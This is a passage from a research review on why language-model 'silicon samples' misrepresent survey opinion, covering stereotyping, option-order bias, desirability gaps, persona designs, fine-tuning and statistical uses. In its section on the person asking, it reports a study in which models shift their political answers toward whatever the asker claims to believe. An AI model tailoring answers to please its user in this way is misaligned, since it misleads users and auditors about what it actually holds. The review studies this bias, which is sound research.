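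Within countries, the simulated answers barely predicted individuals' real answers. Their typical correlation with the real person's answer was at most 0.028, compared with 0.210 for a regression on five demographic facts. By the formula for best guesses, a method that made full use of those five facts would have a variance ratio of about 0.21. The simulated answers had a ratio of around 0.6, but when Wang ran the simulation again, 95% of the variance within countries was random variation between runs. Without that random variation, the ratio would have been only about 0.13 (0.6 × √0.05).

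This is strong evidence that a label can take the place of a person, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence for stereotyping in the usual sense, because the simulated countries were too similar. With the full profile, the standard deviation of their averages was only 0.28 times the real one. Unlike party labels, which exaggerate differences, country labels apparently shrink them. This may be because American writers describe the two parties as opposites far more often than they rank Bulgaria against Finland on trust in the police. Wang cautions that the results can't show whether the model learned from surveys, online discussion or national stereotypes, because all three could produce the same ranking.

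Stereotyping also depends partly on later training. Pretraining may supply the stereotype, and later tuning may train the model to apply it whenever a prompt mentions a party. In the four-word lists, this tuning made a persona's party easier to recognize.

### Errors that change from topic to topic

The sociological study *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the errors have any social or political pattern. It found that models had a strong bias and little variance on each topic, but that the bias changed randomly from one topic to the next, a pattern it calls "machine bias". An early version of the paper, quoted in the French reading note *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), adds that social traits in the prompt hardly moved the answers. It also argues that a gap between simulated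 and real answers shows social bias only if the model consistently favours the position of some person or group.

One way to state the disagreement is to split the error on each question into two parts:

error = overall lean + topic error.

If safety or preference tuning gives models a liberal lean, the average error across questions should be large, and most errors should point in the liberal direction. Under machine bias, the average error is near zero and the topic-specific errors are large. Distinguishing these explanations takes many questions because topic-specific errors cancel out slowly. If they have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over *n* questions is uncertain by 10/√*n*, which is 5 points for 4 questions and 1 point for 100. According to Wang, Boelaert and colleagues used four questions in five countries. Four questions are enough to show that errors vary, but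 too few to rule out a moderate lean.

Other evidence does show a lean, at least when models estimate public opinion without personas. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked several models how favourably Americans saw Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024. Many put Harris's favourable share at 60 to 80% or more, when polls were close to an even split. Their errors for Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10 points, and changed direction depending on the poll. The study suggests that models may have had different information about the two candidates, so even this lean may not reflect a consistent ideology.

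Under machine bias, a model gives nearly the same answer whatever the persona's social traits. This fits the single-answer pattern well but fits the party-line pattern badly, because simulated partisans' answers there depend too strongly on their party.

### Misread scales and favourite letters

Some errors that seem political, and could be mistaken for effects of safety training, come from the form of the question. In Wang's European simulation, Qwen ranked countries almost backwards on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish (a correlation of −0.82) and whether same-sex couples should be able to adopt (−0.73). The model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions in all, and on 10 of them a higher number meant *less* of what the question asked about. The prompts gave the range of numbers without explaining what each end meant. When Wang described the two ends in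 words, adding the country's name improved the ranking on 8 of 10 such questions instead of making it worse.

A preference for certain options could even produce near-constant answers by itself. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, without personas. The questions covered facts such as health insurance and citizenship, on which nobody has reason to be cautious. All the models tended to choose options labelled "A", and some of the smallest did so almost regardless of the question. If a researcher always listed the options in the same order, a model like that would give nearly every persona the same answer.

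This tendency was about as strong in tuned models as in base models, so safety training isn't needed to explain it. Averaging over all possible orders of the answer choices removed it, but base models' answers were then split nearly evenly on every question, and tuned models' answers were usually still too evenly split. GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. As a result, models seemed to represent whichever social groups had the most evenly split answers, which could be mistaken for a political lean.

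All of these models are old, and larger ones showed less of the problem, but it may not have gone away. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) varied the wording and options of World Values Survey questions in ten ways for nine more recent models and still found similar biases.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

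The table compares what each explanation predicts for a partisan question. The last column matters most for the safety explanation, because political caution should have little or no effect where nothing is politically sensitive.

| Explanation | Disagreement within a party | Gap between the parties | Nonpolitical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average | none | correct | equally flat if equally hard to predict |
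| Giving the commonest answer | none | nothing or everything | equally flat if equally hard to predict |
| Preference tuning | too little | depends on what raters reward for each persona | flat as well |
| Stereotyping | usually too little | too wide | too wide between any groups with a reputation |
| Machine bias | too little | too narrow | flat as well |
| Favourite option | little or none | little or none | flat as well |
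| Safety or neutrality training | depends on the route | too narrow | little affected |

Questions on which both parties lean the same way would be especially useful for telling these explanations apart. If the model gave every persona the most common answer, the gap between the parties would disappear. Stereotyping would widen the gap, while neutrality training would shrink it and leave many personas in the middle, if the question has a middle option. Most studies report only averages over many questions, which mix these questions with ones where the parties are on opposite sides.

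Researchers could also compare sensitive and harmless questions that personal facts predict equally well. If political leaning explains 10% of the variance in real answers about both abortion and a harmless topic, guessing should reduce the variation in simulated answers equally for both. Any further loss of variation on abortion would be evidence that safety training is a cause. Ye and Yoganarasimhan made a rough version of this comparison using a political and a nonpolitical survey, but they didn't match the questions.

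Changing the order of the candidates would be an easy way to investigate Gemini's constant presidential vote. If the answer followed a position in the list rather than a candidate, the cause would be a tendency to pick the option in that position. If it stayed with one candidate for both parties' personas, machine bias or a one-sided reward would be more likely.

The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are stereotyping and neutrality training that teaches a model to recite each side's standard position, because both make simulated partisans too typical. A stereotype learned from ordinary text should already appear in a base model that can follow the persona, and it should extend to groups that no developer tries to treat even-handedly, such as city and country people or fans of rival teams. A habit learned from balanced political replies should appear only after tuning, and mainly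 on the subjects those replies covered.

Preference tuning raises a similar problem because safety is one of the things raters reward. If a developer has published its reward model, the program that scores answers during tuning, a researcher could use it to score two answers from a Republican persona, one that follows the party line and a milder one that dissents. A higher score for the party-line answer on both taxes and abortion would suggest that tuning rewards staying in character in general. If the milder answer scored higher only on abortion, that would be much better evidence that safety training is a cause.

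## Tests that change the prompt, the answer format or the training data

Researchers can also test the safety explanation by leaving a model's safety training in place and changing something else. If rewording a question or asking for percentages restores the missing disagreement among simulated respondents, the model already had the information, and the problem was at least partly how the researchers asked.

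Asking models for percentages has restored the most disagreement among simulated respondents, while rewording the questions has helped much less. Researchers have also added dissenting views to the personas and trained models further on real survey answers. Both methods brought simulated answers closer to human ones, but they also give a model information about the public that it may never have had, so these tests are less useful for finding out what went wrong.

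### Wording that invites franker answers

Respondents often give the answer that sounds respectable, and survey researchers have developed wordings to discourage this. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* tested four such wordings on GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model answered ten ANES questions, on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance, for 5,441 personas.

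For nine of the questions, the researchers labelled one answer as the most socially approved, such as more government help with the cost of health insurance. Where the options had no order, they measured

desirability gap = simulated share giving the approved answer − human share giving it.

For ordered scales, they compared average positions instead. With the original ANES wording, all three models had a positive average gap, between 0.12 and 0.22.

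This looks like the social-approval route, but the approved answer was also the more left-wing one on every question. Two questions on which left and right hardly differ could help separate approval from ideology, but their results conflict. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was 0.30 on drug addiction, well above its average, and −0.05 on gender roles.

The most effective change was to ask what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. This cut the average absolute gap by about a fifth for the smaller Llama (from 0.31 to 0.25) and for GPT-4.1-mini (from 0.20 to 0.16), but made no clear difference to the larger Llama. Reversing the questions gave unstable results. The other two changes widened GPT-4.1-mini's gap, by a third when the researchers promised not to judge the answers and asked for sincerity, and by a fifth when they told it to reason objectively.

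The researchers suspect that the gap comes largely from training that suppresses harmful stereotypes, but they couldn't test this because all three models had received such training. The third-person result fits their suspicion, since a model might soften an opinion less when attributing it to someone else. A simpler explanation could also account for the result: the new wording makes it clearer that the researcher wants a prediction. About four fifths of the gap remained even with the best wording.

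A follow-up with European respondents included a question about having a strong leader, on which answers in the Taiwan study were especially compressed. GPT-4.1-mini's answers again leaned towards the approved one, with gaps of about 0.25 to 0.34 in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. Third-person wording, combined with more neutral language on some questions, narrowed the gaps by only 0.02 to 0.05.

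These results don't show whether disagreement within the parties returned, because the study compared whole samples. It also drew each persona's traits independently, so some of its strong Republicans were liberals by chance.

### The same facts in a different order

The order of the facts in a persona prompt can change the results. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same facts about 200 CES respondents in 100 random orders and had it answer 30 policy questions each time. On 13 of the questions, support varied by at least 10 percentage points across the orders. Support for allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

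These extremes exaggerate how much the results varied across orders. The standard deviation was only 1.3 to 4.0 points, and the highest and lowest of 100 results usually lie about five standard deviations apart by chance alone. Random draws could also account for some of the variation. If every persona's answer were a coin toss, support among 200 personas would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. Running a single order 100 times would measure this random variation, and comparing it with the variation across orders would show how much order contributes.

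The model's training was the same throughout, so training alone can't explain why the results changed. The experiment tracked only total support, so it doesn't show whether any prompt order restores disagreement within parties. It is mainly useful as a warning that small changes in other tests may also depend on prompt order. When removing a model's refusals changes a result by two or three points, as it sometimes did in the Taiwan study, researchers should check that the change appears in several orders.

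### The person who seems to be asking

Changing who appears to ask the question produces a much larger shift. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 of Pew's most partisan questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered without personas, and the researchers checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

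When the prompt didn't say who was asking, 70 to 77% of the answers were closer to the Democrats'. Adding one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican cut this to between 14 and 43%. The share rose to between 85 and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and changed by no more than 5 points when the asker claimed to be an academic researcher.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models treat an unnamed asker as someone who expects liberal answers. For 30 of the questions, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time for an unnamed asker, 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. These replies are only suggestive, since a model's account of its answers may not match how it produced them.

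The shifts look more like a habit of agreeing with the user than like neutrality. Preference tuning could teach this habit on any subject because raters tend to like replies that agree with them. Part of the liberal lean that other researchers found in tuned models may therefore depend on the prompt.

The same tendency might affect silicon samples. Describing a persona as a strong Republican hints at the answer the researcher expects, and a model that follows such hints would give the party line. The simulated parties would then be further apart than the real ones, which is what most comparisons with real surveys have found. To test this, a researcher could keep the same Republican personas and vary only the stated politics of the person running the survey.

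### One answer or a whole distribution

Changing the answer format provides the best evidence that models can describe more disagreement than they usually produce. When GPT-4o-mini gave percentages for a group instead of answering as one member at a time, most of the missing variation in opinion returned. Gong and colleagues found that the average opinion was also closer to the human average in 73% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. Individual answers did better mainly where nearly everyone in the real group agreed.

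GPT-4o-mini had to write a justification before each answer it gave as an individual, which may have widened the contrast. Once a model has written why a conservative would oppose a policy, it is unlikely to choose support. The researchers didn't test individual answers without a justification, so part of the lost variety may come from that step.

Even with percentages, the error in average opinion was 0.065 larger on a scale from 0 to 1 for very conservative groups than for moderates, but only 0.013 larger for very liberal groups. Shor and colleagues found a similar imbalance with individual answers. In every model they compared, the median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. For GPT-5 mini, it was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats.

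The missing disagreement and the larger errors for conservatives seem to have partly separate causes, since a new format largely fixed one but not the other. The errors for conservatives could come from training on socially approved answers or from training text that contains less about what conservatives think.

Ahnert and colleagues compared answer formats on a far larger scale, with ten tuned open models and 32 million simulated answers. The questions covered votes in one American and two German elections, and opinions on social change. Asking the models for percentages for each persona gave the most accurate subgroup results overall. On the three vote questions, this reduced the error by 1 to 7 points compared with making the models choose a single option.

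A model that must name one candidate will almost always get unusual voters wrong, but a model that gives percentages can assign some probability to the candidate they chose. The voters a statistical model found hardest to predict included a strong Democrat who voted for Trump and an extremely conservative Republican who voted for Clinton.

The format mattered most when the researchers read the probability of the answer's first word, as many studies do. On the German votes, percentages beat this method by 22 points for 2017 and 30 points for 2025. First-word probabilities were also unstable. When the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, the largest models' agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.27 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.74 for a forced choice. Letting models reason at length did not consistently improve the results.

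Ahnert and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be responsible, because it trains models on tasks that resemble a forced choice and so makes their raw probabilities a poor guide to opinion. If they are right, this training could distort simulated answers even in a model with no special caution about politics. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures the same conflict by counting how often, for the same group and question, a model's answer with the highest stated percentage differs from its answer with the highest probability. When the two differ, the model has no single prediction that a researcher could recover by asking more carefully.

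However, the format can't explain all of the lost variety. *Emulate or Estimate?* had models answer in their own words, as in an interview, and used another model to sort the replies into the survey's categories. This removed any preference for a particular letter or position, but base models still gave more varied answers than models with later training. The first-word probabilities supported the same conclusion, so later training seems to account for some of the loss.

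### Personas with dissent built in

Percentages describe a group, but they don't produce individuals whose answers fit together. Bang and colleagues designed latent-predisposition personas for that purpose. These give each simulated respondent a few stable reasons to depart from the party line, in five steps:

1. Draw the person's interest in politics at random, with a 25% chance of high, 35% of medium and 40% of low.
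2. Draw the importance of six values, such as tradition and personal success, also at random. Because values cut across the parties, they can link a person's opinions in ways that party does not.
3. For each issue, draw how far the person departs from others with the same general politics. Highly interested people never depart, those with medium interest do so on about half of issues, and those with low interest on about four fifths.
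4. Describe all this in the prompt, read the model's probability for each answer, and sharpen the probabilities so that the person answers consistently.
5. Adjust the answers to match the known human shares within each party.

One of the resulting personas is a college-educated man in his thirties, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics. According to the prompt, he is somewhat more conservative than like-minded people on climate change and noticeably more liberal on bank regulation.

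The sharpening in step 4 uses the formula

sharpened probability ∝ probability^(1/τ).

The team set τ to 0.15, which sharpens a 60 to 40 split to about 94 to 6. With ordinary personas, this sharpening would make matters worse, because everyone in a party would give nearly the same answer. These personas differ from one another, so sharpening makes each one more consistent without making them all alike.

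Consistency matters because the simpler remedies mostly add noise. Raising the temperature or adding a reminder that real people hold mixed views makes answers vary more, but the same persona then contradicts itself. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they changed sides 8.1% of the time. Qwen's personas changed sides 15 to 18% of the time with the simpler remedies and 7.4% of the time with the new method.

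The team's main measure of error was the difference between the correlations among simulated answers and those among human answers. The table compares methods at 90% of human consistency. Its last column shows how much of the avoidable error the new personas removed. Avoidable error is the amount by which the best rival method's error exceeds the difference between two samples of real people.

| Survey | Model | Best rival | New personas | Two human samples | Avoidable error removed |
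|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.15 | 1.65 | 1.10 | 48% |
| GSS | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.36 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 39% |
| Federal spending | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 32% |
| MTurk | Gemma-4-26B | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.10 | 43% |
| GSS | Gemma-4-26B | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Federal spending | Gemma-4-26B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 18% |

These figures measure how well each method combines opinions in the same person. Step 5 gives every method the share of human respondents in each party who chose each answer, so the figures don't show how much disagreement the personas restore by themselves.

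GPT-6.1-Sol benefited less. After the adjustment to party shares, its error was 2.22 with the new personas and 1.91 with the reminder that people hold mixed views. The model tended to apply each stated departure to every question on an issue, which made its answers on that issue too consistent.

The results count against one version of the safety explanation, in which a model avoids voicing dissent from a party's positions, because the models gave dissenting answers once the prompt said that a person dissented. Prompt length doesn't explain these answers, since replacing the new details with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error on the MTurk survey from 1.68 to 2.10.

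But the researchers set how often respondents departed from their party, and assigned the departures at random. On the MTurk questions, adding the departures to Qwen's ordinary answers numerically worked almost as well (an error of 1.74) as describing them in the prompt (1.65), so little of the gain depended on what Qwen had learned about people. Gemma's error barely improved with the numerical method and fell substantially only when the prompt described the departures. The experiment therefore shows that these models can answer as dissenters when prompted to, but it doesn't show that they can predict who dissents.

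### Further training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, here by training it further on real survey answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* is an unusually strict test because its researchers registered their predictions before people answered the new questions. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, with each person's answers to 258 earlier questions, and had it answer 22 questions planned for the 2026 survey. A new sample of 1,161 residents then answered the same questions. The researchers also tested two fine-tuned versions, each trained on the answers of only 85 people from an earlier year.

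On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model's answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the residents. Fine-tuning raised the model's variance to 0.09, which closed about three quarters of the gap. It helped less with identifying which questions divide people. The rank correlation between simulated and human variances rose from 0.31 to 0.44 for one fine-tuned version and 0.43 for the other, while the correlation between two halves of the human sample was 0.92. The increase was enough to pass the registered threshold, but with only 22 questions it could easily be due to chance.

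Few of the questions were partisan, and conservatives and liberals differed little on most of the topics, such as local businesses, travel and open windows. This limits what the study can show about party-line answers, but it helps assess the safety explanation, because the original model's answers were too uniform on subjects that call for no caution. In the simulation, 85% of residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% in the survey, and 75% wanted to stay in their current home, compared with 30%.

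The temperature of 0.3 probably contributed to this. Temperature works like τ in the sharpening formula, so a setting of 0.3 turns a 60 to 40 split into about 79 to 21 before the model draws an answer.

Of the two fine-tuned versions, the one trained on 2024 answers better reproduced the differences between conservatives and liberals. Its rank correlation with the human results was 0.54, compared with 0.11 for the version trained on 2025 answers. Ten of the 22 questions had also appeared in the 2024 survey, so the more successful version may have learned from answers to some of the same questions.

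In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) trained models directly on the distribution of answers. They used three open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and five large surveys, including the World Values Survey and two from China. In the first stage, each model learned to match the answer shares of every group in a small human sample. In the second, it learned how those shares shift when one trait changes, such as living in a city instead of the countryside. This improves estimates for small groups by using what the larger groups have in common.

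The team measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the full survey. The models' average errors were between 0.81 and 0.95 before training and between 0.10 and 0.11 afterwards. However, the small human sample alone had an error of only 0.135, so a researcher who ignored the language model and reported the sample would get about 96% of the improvement. Most of the improvement therefore came from new information about the population.

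Testing a trained model on questions or populations absent from its training is a better way to find out what information it contained before that training. Huang and colleagues did this too, and the average error fell by a third to two fifths. The models may already have contained relevant information that their original answers didn't reflect, but they may also have learned general facts from the training data, such as how widely people's answers usually spread over a five-point scale.

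Neither fine-tuning study can show why the original answers were inaccurate, because training on human answers gives a model examples of the right amount of disagreement whether the original fault came from safety tuning, stereotypes or a misread scale. A more informative test would train a model only on harmless questions, such as those about shopping and travel, and then test it on both harmless and political ones. If disagreement returned on the harmless questions but not on equally predictable questions about abortion or immigration, a cause specific to political subjects would be much more likely.

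## What simulated answers can and cannot be used to measure

The harm done by overly uniform simulated answers, whatever their cause, depends on how researchers use them. When the answers follow party lines too closely, the overall percentages can be nearly right while any estimate that depends on disagreement within the parties is badly wrong. Most analysis of survey data beyond the headline figures depends on such estimates. Adding simulated answers to a human sample is much safer than replacing the humans, but on partisan questions it may improve the estimates little more than knowing each person's party would.

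### Toplines and groups

When every persona gives its party's majority answer, the estimate of overall support is just the share of the sample that belongs to parties whose majority supports the policy. In the worked example, Model B's estimate is 50% when real support is 55%, and it would still be 50% if every real Democrat supported the policy. Increasing the sample to 10,000 personas would reduce the conventional margin of error to about 1 point, but the estimate would still be 5 points off.

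Some simulated toplines are close to those from human surveys. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports on a comparison led by researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University. They gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in the UK, recruited through seven online services, and to simulated respondents from the company Electric Twin. The simulated results closely matched the human ones. But the seven services rely on volunteers, some of them recruited through Facebook and Instagram, so matching their answers is not quite the same as matching the public's. A close topline is also weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for each group within the sample.

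Many commercial users care about groups. Chen and colleagues worked out what would happen if a company or campaign used simulated answers to choose a target group. For each question and each trait, such as education or political leaning, they found the group with the most extreme views and measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the typical gap was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. The simulated data gave the wrong target group in 50% of cases on the GSS and 72% on the World Values Survey.

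The simulated data also showed large divisions where real people differed little. In 28% of the World Values Survey cases, real groups differed by 10 points or less and simulated groups by 25 or more. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap between education levels was less than 5 points among real people and 74 points among simulated people.

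Chance probably accounts for some of these errors. Chen and colleagues had only about 100 simulated respondents per question but estimated the real shares from the full surveys. A sample of 100 real people, split into several groups, would often point to the wrong group too. Running the same analysis on small samples of real people would show how often this happens. But a gap of 74 points is far too large to be due to chance.

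By contrast, simulated answers understate differences *within* a party. Suppose that 40% of young Republicans and 20% of older ones support the policy in the worked example. Model B's simulated respondents in both groups all oppose it, so a campaign using them to look for persuadable Republicans would find none.

*Answering the persona, not the person* measured how much personas allow for such differences. The researchers built 14,000 simulated Europeans, each based on one real person's traits, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions. In units of human variance, the traits explained 0.47 to 0.62 among simulated respondents and 0.19 among real people. Repeating the questions didn't restore the missing variation, because answers varied between runs only 12% as much as human answers vary for reasons the traits don't explain. The researchers conclude that simulated respondents can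 support comparisons of broad segments but not of people within a segment. Chen and colleagues' results make even the broad comparisons look doubtful unless someone has checked them against human data.

Hard-to-reach groups are probably the worst ones to simulate, although they are the most tempting. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two open models on more than 70,000 combinations of person and question from the US part of the World Values Survey. Detailed personas did not clearly improve the simulated answers overall, and they disproportionately distorted those of underrepresented groups.

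### Regression coefficients

A regression estimates how an opinion changes with one trait when the others stay the same. In the worked example, the coefficient for being a Democrat should be 0.5, but Model B's answers give 1. With party included, the coefficients for age, income and religion are 0, because party alone predicts every answer. The standard errors are also 0, so the estimates look perfectly certain. Model A's answers, which all support the policy, give a coefficient of 0 for every trait, including party.

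The most detailed measured case comes from a workplace survey, not a political one. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer as Lithuanian employees, using the same human survey as their study of decision models. They looked for indirect effects, such as an attitude to change at work affecting performance by making people more or less engaged. Seven possible effects were not significant in the human data, but four of them were significant in the simulated data. The human survey had only 263 respondents and could have missed weak effects, so some of the four might be real.

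In a second test, a regression fitted to simulated answers predicted real people's answers with an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average answer for everyone. A regression fitted to real answers reached 0.28.

Some coefficients were close to the human ones. Changing a persona's job role moved its answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46, and changing its education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44. So a model can get the effect of a stated trait about right and still get the relationships among the answers wrong. Party may be harder to simulate than job role, because simulated partisans are usually so far apart. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also note that in the 2023 feeling-thermometer experiment, marginal effects differed from the human ones even though the averages matched.

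### Links between attitudes

Many political scientists study how opinions fit together, for example whether people who want lower taxes also want stricter immigration rules. Suppose the worked example has a second policy with the same support in each party, and that opinions on the two are unrelated within a party. The covariance between the two answers is then the between-party variance, and their correlation is

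0.0625 / 0.2475 ≈ 0.25.

In Model B, every Democrat supports both policies and every Republican opposes both, so the correlation is 1.

Real models show a weaker version of this effect. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 GSS on 52 attitude questions. They measured how much of the variation a single dimension could explain and how strongly all the answers depended on one another. By both measures, the simulated attitudes were much more tightly linked than people's. Holding the persona's traits constant weakened the links far more in the simulated data than in the human data, which suggests that the traits in the prompt create much of the excess. The models also exaggerated the main dimension and lost the smaller ones. A researcher using simulated answers to look for voters who are left-wing on economics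 and conservative on social issues could easily conclude that there are hardly any.

The persona isn't the only reason simulated answers are too strongly correlated. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compared correlations within groups of respondents and found stronger ones in the simulated data than in the real data in 98.2% of 738 comparisons. In its opinion surveys, the median correlation was 0.13 among people, 0.48 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.64 to 0.70 for three open models. The title suggests a cause unrelated to politics or safety, which is that each answer influences the next when a model writes a person's answers one after another in the same text.

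Asking every question separately removes that influence but creates the opposite problem. Among personas with identical descriptions, answers to different questions are then combined at random, so the only links left are those that come from the description. A study can therefore find ideologues or people with unconnected opinions depending on which method it uses. A researcher who only wants to know how strongly two attitudes go together in the population may do better to ask the model for that directly. Bang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models predicted such associations fairly well.

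### The right answers from the wrong people

A simulated sample can have correct toplines and correlations without containing the right people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested this by treating each respondent as a list of 100 answers. For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar list. They then took the distance within which 95% of real people had a simulated match, and divided it by the distance within which 95% had a match among other real people. A ratio of 1 means the simulated sample covers the public as well as another human sample would, and a higher ratio means it leaves some people without a close match.

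The data come from the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES, and the ANES personas could include party and ideology. The table compares six language models with two simple statistical methods. One draws each answer independently from the distribution of human answers for the group. The other, a copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

| Source of the sample | World Values Survey | ANES 2024 |
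|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws from human toplines | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Six language models, toplines corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, a method that ignores every link between a person's opinions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the statistical methods were fitted to data from the same people they were tested on. The last row is fairer because the models there also have the human toplines. With these, they beat independent draws but not the copula, so they contain some information about which opinions go together, though less than a table of correlations does.

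The models failed in two ways on the ANES. Three of them produced respondents who clustered around typical people and missed unusual ones, as near-constant answers would. The other three also produced people unlike any real respondent, which adding variety would not fix. On the World Values Survey, increasing the simulated sample from 100 to 10,000 per group did not bring the score of any of the three models tested at that size down to 1. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the larger models in the study, scored about as well as independent draws on the ANES but still worse than the copula.

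### Change over time

Party-line answers hide large changes in opinion and exaggerate small ones. If support among Democrats in the worked example fell from 80% to 60%, the real topline would fall by 10 points and Model B's would not move. If support among Democrats later fell from 51% to 49%, the real topline would fall by 1 point and Model B's would fall by 50.

Drawing answers at random from a model's probabilities would smooth out the jump, but the model would still need information about the change in opinion. Its training text ends on a certain date, a limit shown by Verasight's error on the Venezuela strike. Adding recent news to the prompt may help, but it may also have pushed the simulated midterm voters too far towards the Democrats.

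Measuring a trend also requires the instrument to stay the same. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn, without giving figures, that developers keep retraining and updating models without notice, in ways researchers can hardly observe. Researchers can also distort a trend by changing their own methods. Anyone who treated Verasight's 2025 and 2026 results as a trend would have reported that Americans were becoming less polarized, but the difference came from a change in the simulation.

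### Testing a questionnaire

Rothschild and colleagues, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), see the least risk in using simulated respondents to test a questionnaire before real people answer it. A simulated respondent can reveal ambiguous wording or a follow-up question that appears at the wrong time, even if its opinions are inaccurate.

Party-line answers can still weaken such a test. If a follow-up appears only for Republicans who support the policy, Model B's simulated Republicans never reach it, though 30% of real Republicans would. A program that picks answers at random can check the routes through a questionnaire more cheaply and thoroughly than a language model. Language models are more useful for spotting confusing wording, which requires some understanding of the text.

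Predicting *how* people will answer is much harder. Researchers pretest questions partly to drop those on which nearly everyone agrees. If simulated respondents nearly all gave the same answer to a question that divides real people, researchers would drop a good question. In the Baltimore pre-testing study, the original model was poor at identifying the questions that divide people.

### Adding simulated answers to a human sample

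A safer approach is to keep the human survey and use simulated answers to make it more precise. This needs a large file that describes the population, such as census records, and a human sample that answers the question. A model predicts an answer for everybody in both. If Y is a real answer, S the simulated one and λ a weight, the estimate is

average of λS in the large file + average of (Y − λS) in the human sample.

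If the model overstates support for a policy by 20 points everywhere, the first part is 20 points too high and the second part 20 points too low, so the error cancels. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that survey statisticians have long used this logic with conventional models.

When the large file is big enough, nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the n people in the human sample:

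variance ≈ [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, S) + λ² Var(S)] / n.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, S) / Var(S), the same weight that Ye and Yoganarasimhan calculated for Gemini's answers. Putting that value back into the formula gives

variance ≈ Var(Y) × (1 − r²) / n,

where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. The survey is then as precise as one with n / (1 − r²) respondents.

If a model gives everyone the same answer, r is 0 and there is no gain. The constant drops out of the estimate, leaving the ordinary survey average. A useless model therefore does not harm the estimate, though it would ruin a survey that relied on it alone.

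Model B does better. In the worked example, its answers have a covariance of 0.125 with the real ones, so

r² = 0.125² / (0.25 × 0.2475) ≈ 0.25,

and 1,000 real respondents become worth about 1,340. But Model B's answers contain only each person's party. A pollster who knows the party mix of the population can get the same gain by weighting the sample to match it, without a language model.

The reduction in variance depends on the weight λ. The best λ for Model B is 0.5, which shrinks its 100-point gap between the parties to the real 50. With λ at 1, the variance is 0.2475 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.2475, the same as without the model. Wei and Zhu warn that badly scaled predictions can even increase the variance.

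The gain also applies only to the poll's overall estimate. Model B gives the same answer for everyone in a party, so it can't improve an estimate of what Republicans think. To improve that estimate, a pollster has to survey more Republicans.

In practice the gains are small. Wei and Zhu tested 37 opinion questions from the 2022 GSS and 46 health questions from another national survey, using about 3 million census records as the large file. On average, using the best language model helped as much as adding 2.8% more respondents on the opinion questions and 2.6% more on the health questions. For conventional statistical models trained on earlier surveys, the figures were 7.5% and 12.2%. Gains for regression coefficients were usually smaller. The personas did not include party because the census doesn't ask about it. A file that included party might raise the figures for political questions.

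The European study, *Answering the persona, not the person*, used richer personas. It reports correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 between its two models' answers and those of the matched people, which by the same formula would be equivalent to adding roughly 7 to 9% more respondents. When the researchers predicted real answers directly from the same traits, the traits explained 19% of the variance. That would be equivalent to adding about 24% more respondents, so the models apparently failed to use most of the information in their prompts.

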